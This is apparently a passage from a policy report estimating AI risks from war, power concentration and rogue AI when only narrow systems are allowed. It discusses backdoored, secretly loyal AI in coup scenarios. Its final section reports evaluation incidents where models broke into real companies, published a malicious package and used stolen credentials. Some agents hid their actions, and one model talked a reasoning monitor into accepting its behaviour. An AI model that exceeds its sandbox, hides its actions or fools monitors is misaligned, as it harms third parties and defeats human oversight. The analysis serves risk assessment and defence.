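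James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He considers a successful disarming strike unlikely even with superintelligence, so his argument applies even more strongly to narrow systems. The defender can add decoys, choose routes at random or, as one colleague suggested, move missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Fearon also cites later work by Geist, who thinks that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be impossible for any computer.

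Glaser's *The end of MAD?* (2025) introduces a set of studies of mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. He sums up America's prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war as "poor and declining". SIPRI also expects large, varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, but thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

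The sceptics are more convincing about the largest arsenals, because an attacker who misses a single submarine could lose several cities. Lieber and Press have the better argument when an arsenal is small and has few hiding places. Even then, the country that owns it would probably build more weapons and put them on higher alert long before anyone attempted a strike. SIPRI thinks that fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

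### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence has to detect a launch, predict the missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and guide an interceptor to each warhead. Machine learning could help with all these tasks. If a first strike had already destroyed most of the enemy's missiles, the defence would only have to stop the rest. Suppose a strike destroyed 90% of 200 missiles and the defence stopped 90% of the remaining 20. Two missiles would get through, and they could still kill more than a million people.

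Governments' responses to missile defences are the best evidence that this worries them. SIPRI reports that Pakistan developed missiles with several warheads partly because of India's defences. Russia is building Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop. NDU Press' *WMD* (2025), a chapter from the US National Defense University, warns that merely trying to build America's planned Golden Dome shield could threaten China's and Russia's ability to retaliate, at least for a time. It predicts either a dangerous and very expensive arms race or new arms-control agreements.

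Missile defence faces even greater physical obstacles than a disarming strike. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it, the defender needs ten times as many interceptors. Some newer missiles can also change course unpredictably. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle bombs in or send them by underwater drone. Missile defence is therefore unlikely to make a nuclear attack safe for the attacker. The greater danger is that rivals respond by building more weapons and keeping them in riskier places.

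### Less time to decide

AI may recognise an attack sooner, which could give leaders more time. But a commander who expects the other side to react at machine speed will feel pressure to do the same. SIPRI is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. Even an operator who understands the system may have no time to examine its reasoning.

Human doubt is especially valuable in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm every ten years, while the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. About 99% of its alarms would be false (0.1 ÷ 0.101). In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly showed incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust a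 usually reliable system might have passed the warning on.

The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows how little time a country can have to assess an incoming missile. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to SIPRI, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Most of this time pressure came from distance and missile speed, but it still gives Pakistan a strong reason to automate its warning system.

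Some experimental evidence about AI advice comes from a 2024 study, cited by SIPRI, in which language models often chose more aggressive options than human participants in fictional nuclear crises. Models have changed a lot since then, and games don't reproduce real crises well. But better evidence will be hard to get because there have been so few nuclear crises.

SIPRI's researchers think this lack of data pushes developers towards language models instead of systems trained only on past crises. A strict rule would forbid those models, and so remove the most plausible kind of AI adviser, but a freeze would let generals keep using today's models for decades.

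Physical distance and existing policy limit the danger. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, whatever software either side uses. France could not launch within minutes of a warning. China and India have usually stored warheads apart from their missiles, although American officials think China may be moving to a faster launch posture. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what human control means.

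Lora Saalman of SIPRI considers it "unlikely" that AI will itself trigger the use of nuclear weapons, because regional tensions and misread signals also matter. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is "not likely" and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. Neither gives a probability. If they are right, warning and decision aids are more dangerous than sensing or missile defence alone, because they affect the decisions leaders make when they are most afraid.

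### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Activists say some armed drones have already done this in combat, but militaries have not yet used such weapons widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Two automated forces could start a fight that neither government wanted. A patrol drone might misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the other side's drones might fire back before any officer understood what had happened. Trading programs caused a similar spiral in 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A stock exchange can halt trading, but rival armies have no shared authority to stop a battle. Still, drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and a government would have to make further decisions before a skirmish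 became a major war.

The risk is greater when the drones are close to nuclear forces. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify a nuclear response. Ukraine's attacks did not lead to nuclear war, which is some reassurance, but a similar attack on both sides' radars during a wider crisis might look like preparation for a first strike.

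Cheap drones could also kill many soldiers and civilians. But if half of all drones each killed one person, killing a tenth of humanity would take about 1.6 billion of them. Ukraine, one of the largest producers, makes a few million a year. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, since attacking troops must cross open ground. Drones therefore add to catastrophic risk mainly because they could start or widen wars between nuclear powers, and because governments could use them against their own people.

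General AI would make robots much more dangerous. In the worst cases in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a hostile state or a misaligned general AI coordinates very large numbers of hijacked robots and vehicles. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots, which would fit well with a narrow-only regime, but they don't assess the weapons that armies build for themselves.

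International rules on autonomous weapons are still a long way off. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules by 2028 but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a strong text. Even an ambitious treaty would probably come too late to affect the first large deployments.

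*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It will have a four-star commander, and each service is creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. An internal memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

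### Would a ban on general AI make war less likely?

A trusted ban would remove the fear that a rival is about to win the race for general AI, but people disagree about how likely that fear is to cause a war. In the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage writes that a crisis or worse is "likely the default outcome" of the way companies and countries now develop AI. He thinks a government might feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons.

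Fearon doubts that general AI would give anyone such an advantage. If every leader agreed with him, a ban would remove little risk of war. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on their beliefs, even mistaken ones. The idea that general AI would give such an advantage has serious supporters, including the Foundation for American Innovation, which published *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* in 2026.

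Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before general AI arrives, when governments must guess what their rivals have, so faster and more open progress might be safer. A ban would prolong that period, perhaps for decades. Good inspections would answer much of her objection by reducing the guessing, but a ban with weak inspections could produce the long uncertainty she fears.

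The regime would also free engineers, money and chips for permitted military work. This would probably have a modest effect, because armies were already investing heavily in autonomy before any ban and their slow purchasing limits how much new technology they can absorb. A freeze would also deny them better general models that would help design sensors and weapons, which might roughly offset the gain from the freed resources.

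Limits on how general an AI system can be do little to make permitted weapons safer. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, suggests that some new military technologies could strengthen defence and ease rivalry, especially if arms control limits what weapons can do instead of how many a country owns. Governments could add such limits to a narrow-only regime, for example by forbidding autonomous attacks near nuclear bases. Without limits of this kind, the regime would allow a narrow system that tracks submarines.

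Inspections would create disputes of their own. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, which makes the fear of spying worse. A government might refuse to let inspectors examine a legal targeting system, and its rival might suspect a covert project. Such disputes can end peacefully. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar in Siberia that broke their missile-defence treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. But an accusation that a rival's covert project could give it superintelligence might lead to calls for force.

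War might account for 15% of catastrophic AI risk. This is somewhat more than its weight in the 2020 survey, because a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity without causing extinction. SIPRI (2026) also finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons while the risk of miscalculation rises. The division below is a judgement.

| Source of AI-related war risk | Points without a regime | Points under a human-level ban |
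|---|---|---|
| Race for general AI | 5 | 1 |
| Better sensing and missile defence | 4 | 4 |
| Faster warning and decision aids | 4 | 3 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | 2 |
| Disputes over compliance | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 11 |

A ban on human-level AI would therefore remove 5 points, which the covered share already includes, and add 1 point, which the covered share does not include. The remaining 11 points (range 7 to 14) are residual narrow risk. A strict rule might leave about 10 points, because armies would lose their general-purpose AI advisers. A ban on superintelligence might leave 13 or 14, because governments would still race to build human-level systems and use them in war.

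## Could narrow systems let a few people take or keep power?

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, police must make arrests, officials must collect taxes, and workers must produce something to tax. Any of them can refuse. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior officials tried to take over the Soviet Union. They had tanks in Moscow, but the special forces they ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

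AI could make such refusals matter less, because replacing a soldier or an official with a machine removes someone who might disobey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup discourages the worst abuses. A narrow-only regime would forbid machines that can do an official's whole job, but it would still allow cameras that recognise faces, drones that shoot, and software that runs a tax office.

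### Which parts of a coup need general AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than humans would let a very small group or even one person seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace their staff with loyal AI systems, developers could build systems that secretly serve them, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

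A president who wanted to replace all human staff with loyal machines would need general AI, because a staff officer or a ministry official does hundreds of different things in a year. Narrow systems could still guard a building, follow a car or fire at anyone who crosses a line. A few thousand armed drones controlled directly by a president's office would be very useful on the first night of a coup. But the drones would need technicians to charge, repair and rearm them, and those technicians could also refuse to work.

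Secret loyalty can be simple enough to need no general AI. A programmer could hide a few lines in a drone's software that hand control to whoever sends a particular signal, and the more weapons run on software, the more places there are to hide such a back door. Only general AI could produce the more dangerous version, a system that passes every security test, works out when a coup would succeed, and gives the same loyalty to the systems it helps to build.

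Davidson and his co-authors name weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking as the abilities that insiders might keep for themselves. Narrow systems could provide much of the weapons design and some of the hacking. Strategy and persuasion require knowledge of nearly everything, so a narrow system would be poor at them. General AI would also give the insiders the labor of a very large staff. A company could run thousands of copies of its best AI strategist without telling outsiders, but the owner of a weapons-design tool would still need engineers and a factory.

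The table divides a coup into steps. The sorting is a judgement and does not come from *AI-Enabled Coups*.

| Step | What narrow systems could do | What would still take people or general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in secret | Very little | Strategy, legal cover, guessing what rivals will do |
| Gain control of armed force | Hidden overrides in drones, attacks on command networks | Winning over or replacing officers |
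| Seize the capital | Armed drones, face recognition to find opponents | Negotiating, improvising, holding buildings for weeks |
| Stop a counter-coup | Tracking officers' phones and cars | Judging who is wavering and what would win them back |
| Run the country | Tax, payment and permit software | Ministries, courts, most police work, the economy |

Narrow systems therefore help plotters more with the violence of a coup than with what comes before and after it. They could still change who wins, because the result often depends on whether the rest of the army thinks the plotters have already won. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. With a swarm of drones that obeyed them from the start, plotters might persuade many officers to stay in their barracks.

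A freeze would also leave today's general models in place, and these could do some of the paperwork in the last row. A government with its own copy of a model could train it not to refuse. But an administration that ran on 2026 models would still need people to check the work and handle anything unusual.

Some of the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* would work just as well for narrow systems. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden override would not control every drone, and auditors could look for back doors. A narrow-only regime would not mandate either precaution.

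### Watching a population

Narrow systems are much more useful to a government that already controls the police. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local officials there buy facial recognition because of unrest and whether it then reduces unrest. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of those contracts with facial-recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that covered at least 30 million people.

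Officials responded to unrest by buying more facial recognition. When a prefecture (a district below the province) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. An economic boom might cause both protests and spending, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only unrest that they could predict partly from local weather, such as thunder and rain. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

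The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Those that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and put a larger share of new recruits into skilled desk jobs. So software was already replacing some of the people a ruler depends on.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by comparing how different places reacted to weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had more facial recognition. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference, so the result probably isn't explained only by modern, well-equipped cities protesting less.

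Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They measured local disputes, and no one has tested facial recognition against a national uprising. Their counts also come from news reports, which miss some unrest because China censors its press, although the counts closely matched those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. The study is still unusually good evidence for an effect that most writers on the subject only assume.

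Government spending on repression also funded better technology. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. In a second paper from 2023, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest.

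Every version of a narrow-only regime would permit all of this, because a face-recognition program only recognizes faces. Narrow programs are bad at understanding what people mean. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers for 16 million people, or roughly one staff member or informer for every 65 inhabitants, and much of their work was listening. A simple filter can flag a forbidden word but misses irony and hints. A general language model can read everyone's messages and judge who is disloyal. A freeze would leave governments with that ability, while a strict rule would take it away from any government that complied.

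### Changing minds

A government that can persuade people needs less force. General models can now persuade people better than human experts can, at least in typed conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again.

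The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage came from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. This would help a propagandist, but the persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

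In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, models were also more persuasive than ordinary political advertising (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). But all the participants had agreed to take part, which most voters don't do when campaigns try to persuade them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a more realistic test with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into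 an open argument.

That seems right for democracies, where people can close the window or use another chatbot. A dictator who controlled the only legal chatbot could keep trying to persuade people for years, on every subject. If one point every eight weeks kept adding up, the shift would be 6 or 7 points a year. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect fades, which suggests the shift would be much smaller.

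American politics in 2026 also shows little sign of mass persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign replied to its chatbot. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, average opinion among the targeted voters would have moved by only 0.2 points. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

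These experiments all used general models to persuade people. A narrow model that could do the same would be hard to build, since arguing about immigration, taxes and hospitals requires knowledge of all three. A strict rule would therefore remove most of this ability but leave the recommendation software that decides which posts people see. That software can't argue, but it gets the attention of millions of people who never agreed to a debate, which the chatbots did not. Under a freeze, a government could use recommendation software to find an audience and a general model to write for it.

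### Owning the best specialist systems

A company with a superhuman system for trading, logistics or design could make its owners extremely rich, and rich owners can buy newspapers and political support. How rich they could get depends on the field.

Large trades move prices against the trader, which limits how much money a trading program can make. The Medallion fund, which has used narrow statistical programs since 1988, earned about 66% a year before fees over its first three decades. At that rate, $1 billion would have grown to about $4 quadrillion, several times all the private wealth in the world. Because of the limit, the fund's managers have kept it to around $10 billion and paid out the profits.

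Logistics has no such limit. A company with better routing and forecasting can charge less, win more customers and collect more data, which further improves its forecasts. This could lead to a monopoly as complete as that of Standard Oil, which refined about 90% of American oil at its height. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Design systems fall in between. A patent on a new drug or chip lasts about 20 years, after which anyone may copy the invention, but a company whose system finds the next invention first can stay ahead for much longer.

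Narrow systems leave plenty of work for people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which a company often saves most by automating only part of a task, even in the long run, because the last gains in accuracy cost far more than the first. Workers do the rest and keep some bargaining power. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a reason to expect more automation. If machines already do the steps before and after a given step, a company may automate that step too, even though people do it better.

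American workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If narrow systems took over a quarter of all paid work, the displaced workers found no new work, and the owners kept the whole gain, the workers' share would fall to 45%. That would be a huge transfer of wealth, but companies would still need workers, and governments would still need the taxes workers pay. General AI could push the workers' share towards zero.

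Wealth also gives its owners only limited protection against a government. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised Chinese regulators in 2020. Private fortunes from narrow AI therefore seem most dangerous in countries where the wealthy already strongly influence elections and courts.

### Gradual disempowerment with narrow systems

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a coup. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well because they needed human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. Voters might use the state to protect themselves from the market, but they would then depend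 on a state that no longer needed them as taxpayers or soldiers.

This argument depends heavily on AI being general, as Kulveit and colleagues more or less acknowledge. Earlier machines automated narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. They think AI is different because it might do nearly all cognitive work, leaving people nowhere to move. If every system stayed narrow, people would probably keep moving to other work, unless there were so many narrow systems that together they covered almost every job. Building that many would take a long time, because developers would need data and tests for each one.

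The cultural part of the argument still applies to narrow systems, but less strongly. Recommendation software already promotes whatever holds attention, and programs that can only write songs or draw pictures could flood the market. But people would still be the audience and write most of the laws, sermons and history books.

Kulveit and colleagues look at the state's taxes, law and security. Under a narrow-only regime, taxes would still come mostly from workers, except in countries where the government owned a few very profitable systems. Oil revenue has already freed governments in several countries from depending on taxpayers, so a ruler would not need general AI to do the same. If the narrow-only rule were strict, lawyers and judges would keep their jobs, because drafting and interpreting laws takes wide knowledge.

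The argument holds up best for security. Cameras, drones and tracking software are all narrow, and the Chinese police data already show fewer hires. An army of specialised machines would still need human commanders and mechanics, but far fewer people could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Force alone may not be enough to keep power, however. In 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to crush Solidarity, a trade union with about ten million members. The army obeyed and the arrests succeeded, but the government could not make a failing economy work without the workers' cooperation. In 1989 it agreed to partly free elections, which Solidarity won. With general AI, a government in the same position might have replaced the workers.

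Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and Kasirzadeh's similar one, for leaving out resistance. Their scenarios contain many processes that make the danger worse and none that counteract it, although people who see a threat usually organise against it. This objection is much stronger when applied to narrow AI than to general AI, because people who can still strike, withhold taxes and refuse orders have ways to make their resistance effective. If machines could do everything, people might object just as strongly but would no longer have this leverage.

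A freeze is harder to judge, because it would keep models that already do a wide range of office work. Companies and ministries would spend decades finding new uses for these models. But they would still need people for difficult cases and most physical jobs, so the models would probably fall well short of making people unnecessary. A freeze might remove about half the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a strict rule perhaps three quarters.

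### The powers that enforcement would create

The regime would itself give governments new powers. Officials would register chips, question researchers, approve training runs and, under the Sanders–Casar bill, decide which companies receive a charter. An authoritarian government could misuse all of these powers, and an international treaty would make the misuse look respectable. The government could, for example, seize a newspaper's servers by calling them an illegal cluster, arrest a dissident programmer for forbidden research, and give charters only to companies owned by the president's friends.

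At first, these powers would mostly affect the owners of large chip clusters and a few thousand AI researchers. Governments already keep comparable records of explosives, aircraft and large bank transfers. Police who want to watch ordinary people can do it far better with facial recognition, which the regime would not restrict.

The danger would grow as algorithms improved and officials had to regulate smaller computers as a result. Inspectors under a freeze would also have to monitor what people ask the permitted models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A government that could read those conversations would know more about people's private opinions than East Germany's secret police did.

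Software on the companies' own servers could reduce this risk by searching for AI research and passing on only the suspicious requests, and a court could decide who sees them. Democracies with independent judges might keep to such limits. Dictatorships would not, but many can already read their citizens' messages, so a narrow-only regime would add less to their power than to a democratic government's.

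Scher and colleagues answer the free speech objection by saying that superintelligence in a few hands would threaten freedom far more. That answer also applies here, because no chip register gives a government anything close to that power. The argument is convincing when a ban is compared with an unregulated race. It doesn't show that a ban is safer than milder rules that let the race continue but require companies to share access and let outsiders look for hidden loyalties. Such rules would need much less monitoring, though they would do less about misalignment.

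If companies withdrew their general models under a strict rule and a government secretly kept one, its leaders would have exclusive access to abilities that everyone else had given up. A freeze avoids this risk because opposition parties, journalists and other governments would all keep models about as good as the leaders' own. Copies that people have already downloaded make inspection harder, but they would also offer some protection against this kind of exclusive access.

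The two governments with the most power in the treaty might also come to rely on each other. Rivalry with other countries has often forced rulers to educate their people, allow some free enquiry and keep their economies working. That pressure would weaken if Washington and Beijing both became authoritarian and agreed to hold back everyone's technology. This is unlikely, because it would take two separate political failures and lasting cooperation between rivals, but it is the most plausible way for the narrow-only regime itself to do permanent harm.

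### How long such a government could last

A dictatorship in one country, however cruel, is not a catastrophe on the scale of the death of a large part of humanity, but one that ruled a billion people or more for generations might be. A dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered all or nearly all of the world and never ended.

Small differences in stability matter a lot over such long periods. The table assumes that a government has the same chance of falling every year.

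| Yearly chance that the government falls | Still in power after 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2% | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |

Narrow systems might move a dictatorship from the first row to the second or third. They would help it prevent protests and catch plotters early. They would help much less with other things that bring dictatorships down, such as a leader's death, a quarrel over succession, a stagnant economy or a lost war. The Soviet government crushed almost all open opposition for decades and still fell after 74 years, mainly because its leaders lost control of their reforms.

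General AI could plausibly do what the last row describes. Loyal machines would not age, change their minds or join a rival, and they could run the economy as well as the police. Under a narrow-only regime, most of the dictatorships that AI could otherwise make permanent would therefore last a long time but eventually end. They would still be terrible for the people living under them, but their descendants would have a chance to recover.

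People who use AI to take or keep power might account for 12% of catastrophic risk. The survey by Saeri and colleagues would suggest a higher figure, but it covered much smaller harms. The division below is a judgement.

| Source of risk | Points without a regime | Points under a human-level ban |
|---|---|---|
| Coups by a small group | 5 | 1 |
| Governments that entrench themselves with surveillance and automated force | 4 | 3 |
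| Concentrated wealth and the gradual loss of people's leverage | 3 | 2 |
| Abuse of the regime's own powers | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

A ban on human-level AI would remove 6 points of risk, which the covered share already includes, and add 1 point that the covered share leaves out. That would leave 7 points (range 4 to 9) of residual narrow risk, of which perhaps 1 involves a permanent loss. A strict rule might leave 5 or 6 points, because governments would lose the models that can read everyone's messages, though they might secretly keep a few. A ban on superintelligence would leave about 10 points, because human-level AI could replace most of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a ruler now needs.

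## Could states with only narrow systems stop a rogue general AI?

A rogue AI is one that acts outside anyone's control and resists being stopped. If one appeared under a narrow-only regime, governments would have no general AI of equal strength to use against it. They would have specialist software, their police and armies, control of the power grid and, under a freeze, the general models of 2026.

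Whether states with only narrow systems could stop a rogue general AI would depend heavily on when they acted. Before anyone finishes a forbidden system, governments can threaten the people building it. In the first hours or days after an escape, the system may depend on a few machines that officials can find and switch off. Once it has copied itself around the world, governments would have to fight it on networks that everyone needs.

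### Before anyone finishes the system

The best-known plan for stopping a rival's project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence, and the threat should deter all of them from trying to build it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that the attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

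*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such attacks are feasible. Leading AI projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that governments would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and a rival may not be able to judge how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a rival hands AI research over to a large fleet of AI systems. They expect such systems to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI replies that the systems might reach it too fast for other states to respond, and that companies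 are automating their research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

A narrow-only regime would solve much of this problem. An undeclared chip cluster or an illegal training run would be a violation, probably years before the project produced superintelligence, so nobody would have to judge how close the project was. MIRI recommends such a change, with warnings tied to chip factories and concentrations of computing power.

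Sabotage might still only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Under Larsen's rule, a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, so a project that lost 11% of its chips would progress only about 9% more slowly. Saboteurs would have to destroy about 59% of the chips to halve the project's speed. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

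Sanctions would work slowly too, because blocking new chips does little to a project that has already hidden enough of them.

A credible threat might also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that continued would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. A treaty strengthens this reply, because a violator could also lose trade and access to legal chips. But these penalties may look small to leaders who expect superintelligence to give them control of the world.

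Another difficulty is that sabotage works as a deterrent only if projects are secure enough to keep out thieves but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). If projects could resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left to stop them, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. A covert project would probably be buried, guarded and disconnected from outside networks, so rivals would be left with only missiles sooner than they would be against a commercial laboratory.

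Even a cyberattack on a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders could make the same choice about Chinese superintelligence.

Governments' best chance would still be to act before the AI is completed. But the estimates for breakdown and secrecy already assume that other governments stop many exposed projects, so reducing the risk again for that reason would be double counting. Only governments' ability to respond after an escape could justify a further reduction.

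### The first days after an escape

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have spread. A highly capable system is most vulnerable just after it becomes independent, before it has built backups elsewhere. Officials could first isolate a data centre, then cut off parts of the network, and shut down power over a wide area only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher warns that such a shutdown would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

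All of this requires somebody to notice the escape. In 2026 AI companies reported real break-ins by their own models, and these reports are the best evidence available on how long noticing takes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

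One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems.

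Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Within two days it had found three, the earliest from April. The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the January break-in went unnoticed for more than a hundred times as long as it lasted.

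The quickest response came from narrow software, PyPI's automatic security system, which removed the malicious package after about an hour without needing to detect that an AI had written it. That is encouraging for a world with only narrow defences, although the package had already done its damage by then.

These incidents may make a future escape look easier to stop than it would be. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, work with other agents or pursue goals of their own. One model stopped when it realised its target was real. A rogue AI trying to survive would erase its tracks, copy itself and avoid attention until it was safe. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their actions, and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

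In other ways the incidents make defence look worse than it is. The companies were testing models without the usual safeguards and were not watching closely. When Anthropic later ran its new live monitors on the incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its argument. A stronger system might produce such arguments on purpose.

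The search also depended on a general model. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for simple signs of internet access, a task a narrow program can do, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 770 years of full-time work to read them. Governments could run such a search under a freeze, but under a strict rule they would have to rely on simpler filters and miss more.

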